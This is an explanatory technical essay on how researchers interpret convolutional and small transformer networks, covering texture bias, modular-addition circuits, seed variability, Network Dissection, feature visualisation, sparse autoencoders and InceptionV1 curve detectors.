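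In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) measured how augmentation affects texture bias, the tendency of networks trained on ImageNet to classify objects by texture rather than shape. Their test uses 1,200 images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a knife with an elephant's skin. ResNet-50, a widely used network, labelled 11.7% of these images by shape and 48.4% by texture. Its shape bias is the percentage of these shape and texture labels that matched the shape, which is 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4), or 19.5%. The measure excludes the remaining 40% of images, which the network labelled as something else.

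Standard training crops each photograph at random, sometimes to as little as 8% of its area. Hermann and colleagues suspected that such crops often cut off an object's outline but keep its texture. When they cropped from the centre instead, shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, and it also rose in the three other architectures they tried. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 70.7%. Next they went back to random crops and added other alterations one after another, with these results in per cent:

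| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 19.5 | 76.6 | 22.4 |
| Colour distortion added | 25.8 | 76.9 | 28.1 |
| Blur added | 30.7 | 76.8 | 29.0 |
| Noise added | 36.1 | 75.9 | 29.8 |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7 | 73.5 | 30.9 |
| Alterations applied more often | 55.2 | 72.0 | 30.4 |
| Training three times as long | 62.2 | 71.1 | 30.5 |

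The first four networks are within a point of each other in ImageNet accuracy, but shape bias nearly doubles between the first and the fourth. The table gives one figure per setting and no spread over seeds, so the smaller increases are uncertain. The total rise of 43 points, with an increase at every step, is much less likely to be due to chance.

The same experiments show how easily a comparison can change two things at once. SimCLR, a method that trains the convolutional layers without labels, reached a shape bias of 37.0%, against 21.9% for ordinary training with labels. But SimCLR also distorts colours and blurs images. When Hermann and colleagues added the same alterations to ordinary training, shape bias rose to 40.4%, so the alterations seem to matter more than the lack of labels.

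A change in the answers also does not show that the network has stopped detecting something. Hermann and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. These classifiers identified the shape in the mixed images 77.9% of the time and the texture 65.6% of the time, although AlexNet itself mostly answers by texture. That layer contained information about shape, but the later layers made less use of it.

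Pooling visibly affects a network's weights. Petrov and colleagues, in *Weight Banding* (2021), studied networks whose last convolutional layer has weights in horizontal stripes. When they trained on images rotated by 90 degrees, the stripes rotated too. When they removed the pooling step, which averages each channel over all positions, and fed the convolutional output directly into a fully connected layer, the stripes did not form. Their explanation is that the stripes preserve some information about how high in the image something was, which averaging would otherwise discard.

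### A setting that seemed to switch algorithms

In the texture experiments, a setting changed how much a network relied on one cue or another. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported a setting that changed the whole algorithm. Their networks are small transformers, not convolutional networks, but the task is simple enough that people can write down what a network might be doing.

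The task is modular addition, which works like telling the time: three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The networks added numbers in this way on a clock with 59 hours. One method is to place the numbers around a circle and add their angles, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock algorithm. In the Pizza algorithm, the network takes the point halfway between the two numbers and finds which slice of the disc it lies in. For inputs a and b and a possible answer c, the scores are

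Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w = 2πk/59, where the frequency k is a whole number that sets how far apart neighbouring numbers lie on the circle. Both scores are highest for the right answer. But Pizza's extra factor falls to 0 when a and b are opposite each other, like 1 and 7 on an ordinary clock, because the halfway point is then the centre of the disc, which belongs to no slice. The networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies. A Pizza network got 32.8% of the sums right with only one of its circles left in place, and 91.4% with three.

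Zhong and colleagues varied the attention rate, a setting for the part of a transformer that determines how much each input counts. At a rate of 0, all inputs count equally, and at 1, their weights depend on the input. Networks trained at low rates looked like Pizza and those trained at high rates looked like Clock, with a fairly sharp change in between. All the networks in this comparison got every validation sum right, so the difference did not show up in their accuracy.

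Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) revised this result in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They trained 703 networks, including some at each end of the attention setting and some without attention, then grouped the neurons by frequency and examined each group as a whole. The supposed Clock networks had the same disc as the Pizza networks, and so did a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Both kinds of network also showed the dependence on a − b that was meant to identify Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

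The revision is convincing because it examines the neurons that do the calculation, while the earlier study inferred the algorithm largely from outputs and their slopes. Still, Zhong and colleagues scored how little the output depends on a − b, on a scale from 0 to 1, and their example of Pizza scored 0.17 while their example of Clock scored 0.85. The attention setting therefore changed how much the outputs depend on a − b, even if it didn't switch the algorithm.

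The networks that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained at the two attention settings also differed threefold in learning rate and 25-fold in the penalty on large weights. The networks came out alike despite these extra changes, which strengthens the finding. If they had come out different, nobody could have said which change was responsible.

One design differed from the rest. Its networks received the two numbers side by side, instead of added together, and arranged them on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count this as the same family of solutions, because projecting the torus in the right way gives the disc. The mathematics is correct, but the more solutions a family includes, the less we learn about a network from knowing that it belongs to that family.

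### Equal accuracy and different weights

Changing the loss function can make the weights easier to read without changing accuracy. Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, compared two classifiers for MNIST digits. Each has a single layer of 784 × 10 weights and no convolution. The ordinary one scores a digit by multiplying each pixel by a weight and adding up. The harmonic one measures the distance d(c) = ‖x − w(c)‖ between the image x and the weights w(c) for digit c, and turns the distances into probabilities:

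p(c) = (1/d(c)ⁿ) / Σₖ (1/d(k)ⁿ)

where n is a hyperparameter. The ordinary classifier got 92.50% of the test images right and the harmonic one 92.49%, a difference of one image in 10,000. But when displayed as pictures, the harmonic weights look like the ten digits and are almost exactly zero around the edges. The ordinary weights are much harder to recognise and include many values at the edges, where there is usually nothing to see.

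The harmonic classifier makes its decisions in fundamentally the same way as an ordinary classifier. Expanding the squared distance gives ‖x‖² − 2w·x + ‖w‖², so the nearest digit is the one with the largest w·x − ‖w‖²/2. An ordinary classifier with the same weights and biases of −‖w‖²/2 would therefore choose the same digit for every image.

The ordinary loss also does not fully determine what the weights look like. Adding the same picture to all ten sets of weights doesn't change the probabilities, because all ten scores change by the same amount. Harmonic loss removes this freedom and leads to weights that people recognise. But the picture for 7 only shows what a typical 7 looks like. Seeing why the classifier chose 7 over 1 still requires looking at the difference between the pictures for 7 and 1, as with the ordinary classifier.

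### Changing only the seed

Baek and colleagues also trained networks on modular addition with 20 seeds. Fully connected networks trained with harmonic loss arranged the numbers in a circle in almost every run, while those trained with the ordinary loss often didn't. So the choice of loss can affect how much the result depends on the seed.

Researchers give quite different impressions of how common these circles are. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls them "a robust empirical regularity" across studies of modular addition. But among the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to perfect validation accuracy, only 34.31% counted as circular, as did about 6% to 12% of deeper ones. These runs also varied in attention rate, and some varied in width. The test for a circle was strict, so the networks that failed it may include near misses. Even so, finding a circle in one trained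 network would have given little reason to expect one in the next.

The best evidence about seeds in convolutional networks comes from Mehrer and colleagues, who changed only the starting weights and kept even the order of the training images the same. In the first layer, their ten versions of All-CNN-C arranged the test images in nearly the same way, but their consistency fell with depth, to 44%. Consistency fell to 71% in a second small architecture and to 62% in AlexNet, where it recovered to 84% in a later layer.

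The versions differ mostly in how they arrange images within each category. When Mehrer and colleagues averaged the activations for each of the ten categories and compared only the averages, consistency in the last layer of All-CNN-C was 88%. Two versions might place the average dog at a similar distance from the average truck but differ in which dogs they represent as most alike. This makes sense because the loss depends on how well a network separates dogs from trucks, not on how it arranges the dogs.

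Consistency between the networks was high after the first pass through the data and fell as accuracy rose during training. Dropout reduced the differences but did not remove them; at the best setting, it raised consistency in the last layer from 44% to about 65%. Mehrer and colleagues advise neuroscientists who compare networks with brains to treat each network like one participant in an experiment and to study groups of networks.

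A different arrangement of images doesn't prove that two networks will behave differently, so stress tests are also needed. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their seed. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet was 75.9%, plus or minus 0.11 points, but the researchers report substantial ambiguity about how such networks perform on other kinds of images.

They also analysed a simpler model in which this can be calculated, with a first layer of fixed random weights and a second layer that learns. With very many units and training examples, any two random first layers lead to the same test error. Yet for any one of these models, some small shift of the inputs can triple its error while hardly affecting a model with a different first layer. Testing one version thoroughly therefore wouldn't show how well the next one will perform on the same inputs.

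### What recurs from run to run

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that some explanations of one network carry over to another at the right level of detail, even though so much changes with the seed. They describe one template that covers all the networks they studied, which had different seeds, depths and hyperparameters. Each network uses a few frequencies. For each frequency, it has neurons that respond when the answer lies in a certain group of numbers, and only the right answer lies in every group whose neurons respond.

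The frequencies can differ from network to network. One network that Zhong and colleagues examined used 17, 3 and 44. McCracken and colleagues prove a bound that explains why the choice matters so little. For 59 numbers, it implies that five frequencies drawn at random have at least a 90% chance of making the right answer's score exceed every other score by more than a tenth of its own value. The finding that a network combines several frequencies therefore holds much more widely than the finding that it uses frequency 17, which is specific to one run.

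The template is looser than a full explanation, and other claims of this kind have failed. McCracken and colleagues recount that one group proposed that networks use the same algorithm for modular addition and for combining permutations (reorderings of a list). A second group then examined networks trained on permutations under identical conditions and found a different algorithm, so the difference was in the interpretation rather than the networks.

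In language models, the results depend on whether the models belong to the same family. Sun and Toneva applied their similarity score to models from two families, GPT2 and Pythia, on the task of completing a sentence with the right person's name. The score averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, which fits earlier studies that traced the mechanisms by hand. A mechanism can therefore recur across models of different sizes in one family but differ in another family that does the same task.

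The tools researchers use to find features can have seeds too. One such tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features out of many. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that sparse autoencoders with different random starting weights can learn different features. Before concluding that two networks have different features, researchers should therefore run the tool on the same network with several seeds to see how much its results vary.

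### Changing the data

An extreme way to change only the data is to replace the true labels with random ones. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) describes training several standard architectures this way, with the model, its size, the hyperparameters and the learning algorithm unchanged. The networks easily fitted the random labels but did no better than chance on new images. The gap between training error and test error grew steadily with the share of labels that were random.

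*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that the experiment rules out one explanation of why networks normally do well on new images, namely that training can only reach simple functions. A network limited to simple functions would have failed to fit the random labels. The original researchers updated their paper in 2021, and the basic result stands.

The random-label experiment is also a strong argument against explaining a network's ability to recognise cats only by its architecture, its hyperparameters and the fact that gradient descent brought its training error close to zero. The same is true of the network trained on random labels, which can't recognise cats.

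Geirhos and colleagues made a subtler change in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019). They used a program that repaints a photograph in the style of another picture, which keeps the shapes but replaces the textures. A network trained on the repainted images learned to classify by shape, because texture was no longer a reliable guide to the label.

Hermann and colleagues then tested whether convolution causes texture bias. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images with conflicting shape and texture, once with the shape as the label and once with the texture. In one set, each image showed a large letter made up of small copies of another letter, and both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones. A network that replaced convolution with attention had a shape bias of 20.2%, close to the 23.2% of a comparable convolutional network. These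 results narrow the original finding to networks trained on ImageNet in the usual way, which are biased towards texture mainly because of their training images.

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, the researchers planted the misleading cue themselves. They added a 3 by 3 pixel box to many of the small photographs in CIFAR-10, placing it so that its position indicated the class. They trained ResNet-18 networks on these images and then continued training on 2,500 images without boxes, a common way of trying to reduce a network's reliance on a misleading cue. The table shows the results when 60% of the original images had boxes, averaged over three seeds. The second row shows results for the paper's own method, which adds terms to the loss that push the network away from its earlier solution and make its average activations similar with and without the box.

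| Further training | No box | Box in the usual place | Box in a random place | Box kept, photograph swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| With the added terms | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.75 |

On photographs without a box, the two methods differ by less than two points. When the box is in a random place, the ordinary network gets only 23.6% right. The last column shows how often each network predicted the class indicated by the box when the photograph showed a different one. The ordinary network did so 83.4% of the time, while the other stayed near the 10% expected by chance. The further training left the ordinary network's reliance on the box almost intact, and a test on photographs without a box would not have revealed it.

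The researchers also compared networks trained with and without boxes. They could join the two kinds by a curved path of low loss, but not by a straight one, even after reordering the channels. Two networks joined by a low-loss path can therefore rely on different cues.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that developers who control behaviour through training data need to know how that data shapes a network's internal structure. They concede that the mathematical connection between this structure and behaviour on new inputs is still unclear. Drawing on Bayesian theory, they suggest that the amount of data may matter as well as its content, because Bayesian inference can favour a simple, less accurate solution over a complex, more accurate one when there are few examples. If gradient descent behaves similarly, adding more images of the same kind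 could change how a network works.

Retraining can also help identify which training images led to a certain answer. Biderman and colleagues distinguish an image's average contribution, over many runs with the data in different orders, from its contribution in the one run that produced the network. The two can differ because images that come late in training have more influence. A bank that wants to know why its own network misread a cheque needs to know the contribution in the run that produced that network.

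### What the recipe fixes

Networks trained on the same data with the same recipe usually differ in accuracy by no more than a percentage point or two on data similar to the training data, and the 50 large ImageNet networks varied much less. They also seem to arrange images the same way in the first layer and to place categories roughly the same distances apart in the last. They differ much more in which channel detects what, how the deeper layers arrange images within a category, and how they respond to inputs unlike their training data.

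A bank that retrains its cheque reader every year can therefore expect similar accuracy each time, as long as the cheques don't change much. But if last year's tests showed that the network read smudged digits well, or that its third channel detected loops, the bank has to repeat those tests on the new network.

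## Finding the features a trained network responds to

Suppose the bank wants to know whether the third channel of this year's network still detects loops. The simplest approach is to run the network on thousands of cheques and look at the images that activate that channel most. If nearly all of them contain loops, the channel probably responds to loops, or to something that usually appears with them.

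*Learned Features* gives the example of a channel whose top images all show a dog with a tennis ball. These images don't show whether the channel responds to the dog, the ball or both. A unit may also respond strongly to one thing and weakly to several others, which the top images would miss. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) therefore divides the range from zero to the highest activation into ten equal intervals and samples images from each.

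### Making an image for a unit

Feature visualisation constructs an image instead of searching for one. The weights stay fixed. The computer starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step in whatever direction raises the unit's activation. For channel z in layer n, it looks for

I* = argmax_I Σ h[n, z, x, y](I)

which is the image I with the largest total activation h, summed over all positions (x, y) in the channel.

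In an edge detector whose rows are each −1, 0, 1, brightening a pixel in the left column lowers the sum, brightening one in the right column raises it, and changing the middle column has no effect. The procedure therefore makes the left column black and the right column white, but leaves the middle column as random noise.

Noise is a bigger problem in deeper layers. *Feature Visualization* (2017) reports that optimising an image without restrictions fills it with fine, meaningless patterns that don't occur in real life but make the unit respond strongly. Pooling seems to be part of the cause, because it creates checkerboard patterns in the gradients used to change the image.

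Researchers therefore restrict the image, which they call regularising it. They can penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, but this suppresses real edges along with the noise. They can shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly at every step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. They can also search only among images that can be produced by a second network trained on photographs. This gives the most realistic pictures, but it may be unclear which parts come from the unit and which from the second network.

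A single optimised image may also show only part of what a unit responds to. The image optimised for one unit in InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier also known as GoogLeNet, had eyes and downward curves that looked like the tops of dogs' heads. When the researchers optimised several images to differ from each other, some had no eyes and one had upward curves. They concluded that the unit mostly responds to fur texture. Photographs confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

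### Scoring units against human concepts

Someone still has to look at these pictures and decide what they show. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced that judgement with a score. They used a collection of images in which people had labelled 1,197 concepts, from colours to whole scenes, mostly pixel by pixel. For each channel, they found the level that its activations exceed at only 0.5% of positions across the collection. They enlarged the channel's grid to the size of the image, marked the pixels above that level, and compared the marked area M with the area L that people had labelled as concept c:

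IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

IoU stands for "intersection over union". The sums run over the images. Suppose a unit is active on 40 pixels, the label "dog" covers 60, and 20 pixels are in both. The union has 40 + 60 − 20 = 80 pixels, so the IoU is 20/80 = 0.25.

Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector if its score exceeds 0.04, so this unit easily qualifies. It would also be among the better detectors in real networks. The *Network Dissection* project page shows ResNet units with scores from 0.087 to 0.293.

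The cut-off is low, however. With the same two areas, four shared pixels would be enough to pass (4/96 = 0.042), even though 36 of the unit's 40 active pixels would lie outside the dog. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that Bau and colleagues don't explain the choice. Bau and colleagues do report that other cut-offs leave the ranking of networks unchanged. This supports using the cut-off to compare networks, but it doesn't help establish whether channel 3 detects dogs.

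A good label can also get a low score. If a unit is active on 0.5% of the pixels and the concept covers 5% of them, the score can't exceed 0.1, even when every active pixel lies on the concept. Units that respond to one part of a large object therefore get low scores.

### What the scores showed

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) extended the study, and also had people describe the units of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes and other people check the descriptions. The table gives the number of units in each convolutional layer that had an accepted description. The last row gives the share of these units whose Network Dissection label people also accepted.

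| Description | Layer 1 (96 units) | Layer 2 (256) | Layer 3 (384) | Layer 4 (384) | Layer 5 (256) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part of an object | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| All | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| Automatic label accepted | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

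Colours and textures dominate the first two layers, and objects dominate the last three. The network developed object detectors without object labels in its training data, because detecting objects helps to tell scenes apart. But even in the last layer, people rejected 29% of the automatic labels for units that people could describe.

To compare whole networks, the researchers counted how many different concepts the units in each network's last convolutional layer detect. ResNet came first, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. This count favours layers with many units, but relative to the number of units, VGG did best. Networks trained on scenes had more detectors than networks trained on ImageNet, possibly because a scene contains many objects.

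Training conditions also affected the number and type of detectors. AlexNets trained without human labels, on tasks such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, developed many texture detectors but few object detectors. One that learned to colour in grey images had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because its input had no colour. Three networks with new random starting weights had similar numbers of detectors. Removing dropout led to more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations during training, raised accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but greatly reduced the number of detectors.

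Further training can also change what a unit detects. When Zhou and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet and continued training it on scenes, only 139 of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer still detected the same concept. One unit, for example, changed from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls.

### Rotating the representation

An earlier study had found that random combinations of units looked as meaningful as single units. If so, naming individual units would be pointless. Bau and colleagues tested the finding on the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. They applied a random rotation, which replaced the units with 256 mixtures of them without losing information.

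Suppose one unit responds to dogs with activation d and another responds to buses with activation b. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new units, (d + b)/√2 and (d − b)/√2. The first responds to both dogs and buses, and the second responds to the difference between d and b. Rotating back recovers d and b.

After the rotation, the layer detected 80% fewer concepts, so single units are special to some degree. ReLU may partly explain this, since it acts on each unit separately and therefore treats the original axes differently from any others. Yet a network can be just as accurate without readable units. If the rotation is undone before the next layer, the network gives the same answers as the original. When Zhou and colleagues instead retrained the layers above, accuracy reached 51.7% with the rotated units and 51.9% with the original ones.

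### Units that respond to several things

Many units don't fit one name even before any rotation. *Feature Visualization* shows one in InceptionV1 that responds to cats' faces, foxes' faces and the bodies of cars. Such units are called polysemantic. We can recognise them when their optimised images or top photographs fall into unrelated groups, but anyone who looks at only one group will misjudge what the unit responds to. If the digit network's third channel responded both to loops and to a certain kind of smudge, test images without smudges would make it look as if it detected only loops.

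The usual explanation is superposition. A network may have more features to represent than units, so it represents each feature with a combination of units, and each unit belongs to several combinations. *Learned Features* reports signs of a poor match between units and concepts in the last convolutional layer of a VGG network. Of the layer's 512 channels, 91 detected dogs and 193 matched no concept.

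In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) tried to measure how much individual units in ResNet-50 respond to several unrelated features. Their index is high when the images that most activate a unit form well-separated groups that match labelled categories and differ in meaning, as measured by a model trained on images and text. Units in later layers scored substantially higher. But because the index relies on labelled categories, it may underrate early units that respond to several textures without names.

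Whether a unit has one meaning also depends on the standard used. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five current standards, including that a unit responds to a coherent set of inputs, has a short description, or plays a single causal role. A unit can meet one standard and fail another. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, add that a unit may seem to respond to a mix of things when it responds to a single pattern people have no word for. This is possible but hard to test unless someone can describe the pattern well enough to predict how the unit will respond to new inputs.

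### Sparse autoencoders

If features are combinations of units, researchers need a way to find the combinations. Sparse autoencoders do this with a second network, which works in two steps. Let x be the list of activations of all the units in a layer at one position in the image. The encoder turns x into a longer list a, with one number for each candidate feature:

a = max(0, W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

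The decoder then tries to rebuild x from that list:

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are tables of weights, and the b terms are biases. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁

The first term is the error in reconstructing x. The second is the sum of the feature activations multiplied by a hand-chosen constant λ, so training favours solutions in which most features are 0. Each column of W_dec is the pattern of unit activations that represents one feature. The length of these columns has to be limited, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking a and enlarging W_dec.

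In an invented example, one unit is polysemantic because it responds to both left-facing and right-facing curves, while a second unit responds only to left-facing ones. A left curve gives the activations (1, 1) and a right curve gives (1, 0). If the autoencoder copied the two units, a left curve would need both features, at a penalty of 2λ. With one feature in the direction of (1, 1) and another in the direction of (1, 0), each kind of curve needs only one feature, and the penalty for a left curve falls to about 1.41λ. Both solutions reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the one with a separate feature for each kind of curve has the lower penalty.

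### How researchers identified the curve detectors

The best-studied features in any convolutional network are the curve detectors of InceptionV1. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) examined ten units in the layer mixed3b. They claimed that the units respond to curves and not to something that merely accompanies curves, respond to many kinds of curve, have no other important function, and together cover every orientation.

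Feature visualisation produced curves every time, even when the researchers asked for varied images. They then studied one unit, number 379, on ImageNet photographs, where it was active in 11% of cases. Many of the photographs that activated it most showed clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. To find what contributed to the response, they multiplied each activation in the previous layer by the weight connecting it to unit 379 and made an image from the result. The contributions came from the curves in the photographs.

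Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how the unit had responded to them. Nearly all the images that activated it strongly showed curves, but the unit is inactive or only slightly active most of the time. The researchers calculated that curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's average activation.

That leaves 45% for images in which Cammarata saw no suitable curve. The researchers attributed this to labelling errors and noise, because their images of the contributions showed faint curves that he had missed. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because an image made from the unit's own weights may look like a curve even when the photograph hardly contains one.

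Drawings are better evidence, because the researchers controlled what was in them. They drew curves of many orientations and radii, and the best raised the activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average. Colour, brightness and filling made little difference. Angles produced a weaker response, which grew as the researchers rounded them into curves. But barely visible changes to a drawing could move the activation by several standard deviations, so the units are less reliable than the name "curve detector" suggests.

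The first two claims therefore look sound, but the third is less certain because of the 45%. The fourth is only roughly true, since the ten units leave two large gaps in the range of orientations. Cammarata and colleagues thought that "double curve" units, which respond to two different orientations, helped fill them.

Few units have received this much attention. The researchers expected to spend a week on the curve detectors but spent months. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, a catalogue from the same project, sorts units into groups. The researchers suspect that some of these groups are "real" but regard many others as categories of convenience.

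### Filling the gaps

Gorton applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1 in 2024. The autoencoder for layer mixed3b had eight times as many features as there were units in its input. Some of its features closely matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to orientations between those the known detectors covered. The network therefore represented these orientations in combinations of units, which a search through single units could not find.

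Gorton also examined a double-curve unit. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features: a left curve, a right curve and another double curve. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a larger λ. In these, the double-curve feature was weaker and the two single-curve features were stronger.

This result supports Gorton's suspicion, but it also shows that the list of features depends on the choice of λ. A researcher who used only the smallest λ might have reported the double curve as a feature of the network. The largest λ is not automatically right either, because a strong enough penalty would also remove real features.

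The first autoencoder was also limited to part of the layer. InceptionV1 splits this layer into parallel branches with filters of different sizes, and Gorton had used only the branch with 5 by 5 filters, assuming that each feature would stay within one branch. A later autoencoder trained on the whole layer showed that features can spread across branches. Even the feature most concentrated in the 5 by 5 branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there.

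### One curve feature or many

A sparse autoencoder assumes that each feature is a single direction, which can only be more or less active. Orientation doesn't fit this well, because a curve can turn continuously through 360 degrees. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, use blocks of several directions instead. Cammarata is one of the researchers on this paper too. Their method rebuilds the activations as

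x̂ = Σ_g z_g D_g

where D_g holds the directions of block g and z_g is a short list of numbers, one for each direction. Only the few blocks with the largest ‖z_g‖ stay active. The length of z_g measures how strongly a feature is present, and its direction shows which version of the feature it is, such as a curve that opens upwards or to the left.

One curve feature can look like many. Suppose, as a simple model, that a curve at angle θ produces the point (cos θ, sin θ), so all the curves together form a circle. A detector tuned to angle φ might compute max(0, cos(θ − φ) − 0.8), which is positive only within about 37 degrees of φ. Ten such detectors, spaced 36 degrees apart, cover the circle, and twenty cover it more finely. But a block with two directions can represent the point itself, and therefore every orientation.

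Fel and colleagues found something similar in InceptionV1. One block stayed active for curves of every orientation, whereas each unit or autoencoder feature covered only a narrow range. The pattern is more complicated than a circle. Its largest component, which accounts for 59% of the variation, goes round once as the curve makes a full turn. The second (18%) goes round twice, so it has the same value when the curve is turned by 180 degrees. A third (12%) goes round three times. Fel and colleagues think the second component explains why some curve units respond to two opposite orientations.

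Fel and colleagues conclude that the many separate curve features are an artefact of the method, not a property of the network. Part of their evidence comes from artificial data with known features, including single directions, circles and spheres. Their blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in each feature, while a sparse autoencoder recovered about 53%. But they built these data on their own assumption about how networks represent things, which they call a hypothesis about real networks, so the test shows only that their method finds such shapes when they exist. In DINOv3, a vision transformer, blocks of two to four directions also described the activations in fewer bits than single directions did. That is a good reason to prefer blocks as a summary, though a shorter description may not match how the network uses the information.

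Some findings about the curve detectors are clearly facts about the network rather than the method. A drawn curve at a given angle always produces the same activations, and those activations change regularly with the angle, whichever method one uses to describe them. But the number of curve features depends on the method. Counting Cammarata's units gives ten, using Gorton's autoencoder gives more, and Fel and colleagues count one.

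Fel and colleagues overstate slightly when they call the separate features an artefact, at least for units. They describe the units as reading from the continuous curve pattern, but the method computes its block from the units' activations. The units are parts of the network, each with its own ReLU, and later layers receive their activations rather than the block. Which description is better depends partly on what those later layers do. If they treat all orientations in much the same way, a single curve feature is a good summary. If one of them uses upward curves to detect the rims of cups and ignores the rest, it matters that upward curves are separate. Finding out what the later layers do requires examining the weights, not only the activations.

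### Misleading pictures and unstable features

Looking at a feature visualisation may not reveal that it is wrong. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann et al., 2023) showed that someone with access to a network can change it so that its visualisations are unrelated to how its units respond to photographs, with almost no change in its accuracy. A regulator who relied on visualisations could therefore be deceived.

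Deliberate deception is probably rare, but Geirhos and colleagues found a related problem in ordinary networks. If the visualisation of a "cat" unit shows what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate mostly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They compared the two layer by layer, taking the similarity between different photographs of the same class as the best achievable result. The network processed visualisations largely along different paths from photographs. Their conclusion that feature visualisation "does not explain how neural networks process natural images" is fair when a visualisation is the only evidence. The case for curve detectors is safer because it also rests on photographs and drawings.

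Sparse autoencoders have a different weakness, which is that their features can change with the autoencoder's own seed, as Biderman and colleagues noted, and with λ, as Gorton's experiment shows. One way to check a feature is to look for a close match in other autoencoders trained on the same activations.

A feature can be real even if it has no match. In the circle model, the first of the ten detectors can start anywhere, so two autoencoders could divide the same circle at different places. None of their features would then match exactly, even though both had found the same curves. Comparing how well the two sets cover the circle would be fairer than comparing them feature by feature.

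### Features that accompany an answer without causing it

People usually name a feature by looking at where and when it is active, which shows what accompanies the activation but not what causes it. For example, in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) describe a vision transformer feature they call "Despair", which was most active on a patch of empty background. They traced the activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the image, and the feature responded only if there was also a frowning face. They checked the first 100 features in each layer by hand and found such a mismatch in about 14% of them at layer 22.

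The problem may be milder in the early layers of a convolutional network than in a transformer, which can combine information from anywhere in the image at every layer. In the digit network, no unit before the final layer can respond to anything outside a 10 by 10 patch. Late units in deep networks usually aren't limited to such a small area.

Someone can make the same mistake when relating a feature to the network's answer. The two-cue classifier that started at (−2, 1) ended with the weights (−1.08, 2.84). In its training examples, a positive shape cue was perfectly correlated with the answer +. Yet the weight on shape is negative, so increasing the shape cue alone pushes the classifier towards −. Someone who relied on the correlation would get even the direction of the effect wrong.

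Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, found that this is common in language models. They switched off single features and compared the change in the model's output with two predictions. The prediction based on how the feature and the output vary together got the direction of the change right in 17% to 35% of cases, while the one based on the slope of the output, computed from the model itself, got it right in 91% to 97%.

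In one example, the model had to complete the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature ranked first by statistical association with the answer hardly changed the probability of "Turkish". Switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example afterwards as an illustration, but the overall percentages don't depend on it.

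These percentages can't be assumed to hold for convolutional networks, but the reasoning still applies. A high Network Dissection score for dogs shows that a unit is active where there are dogs, but not that the network uses the unit to recognise them. Testing that requires changing the unit and observing the effect. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) did this for a scene classifier by removing single units. The four units whose removal most impaired the recognition of ski resorts detected things that are prominent in pictures of ski resorts.

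### What a complete list would leave out

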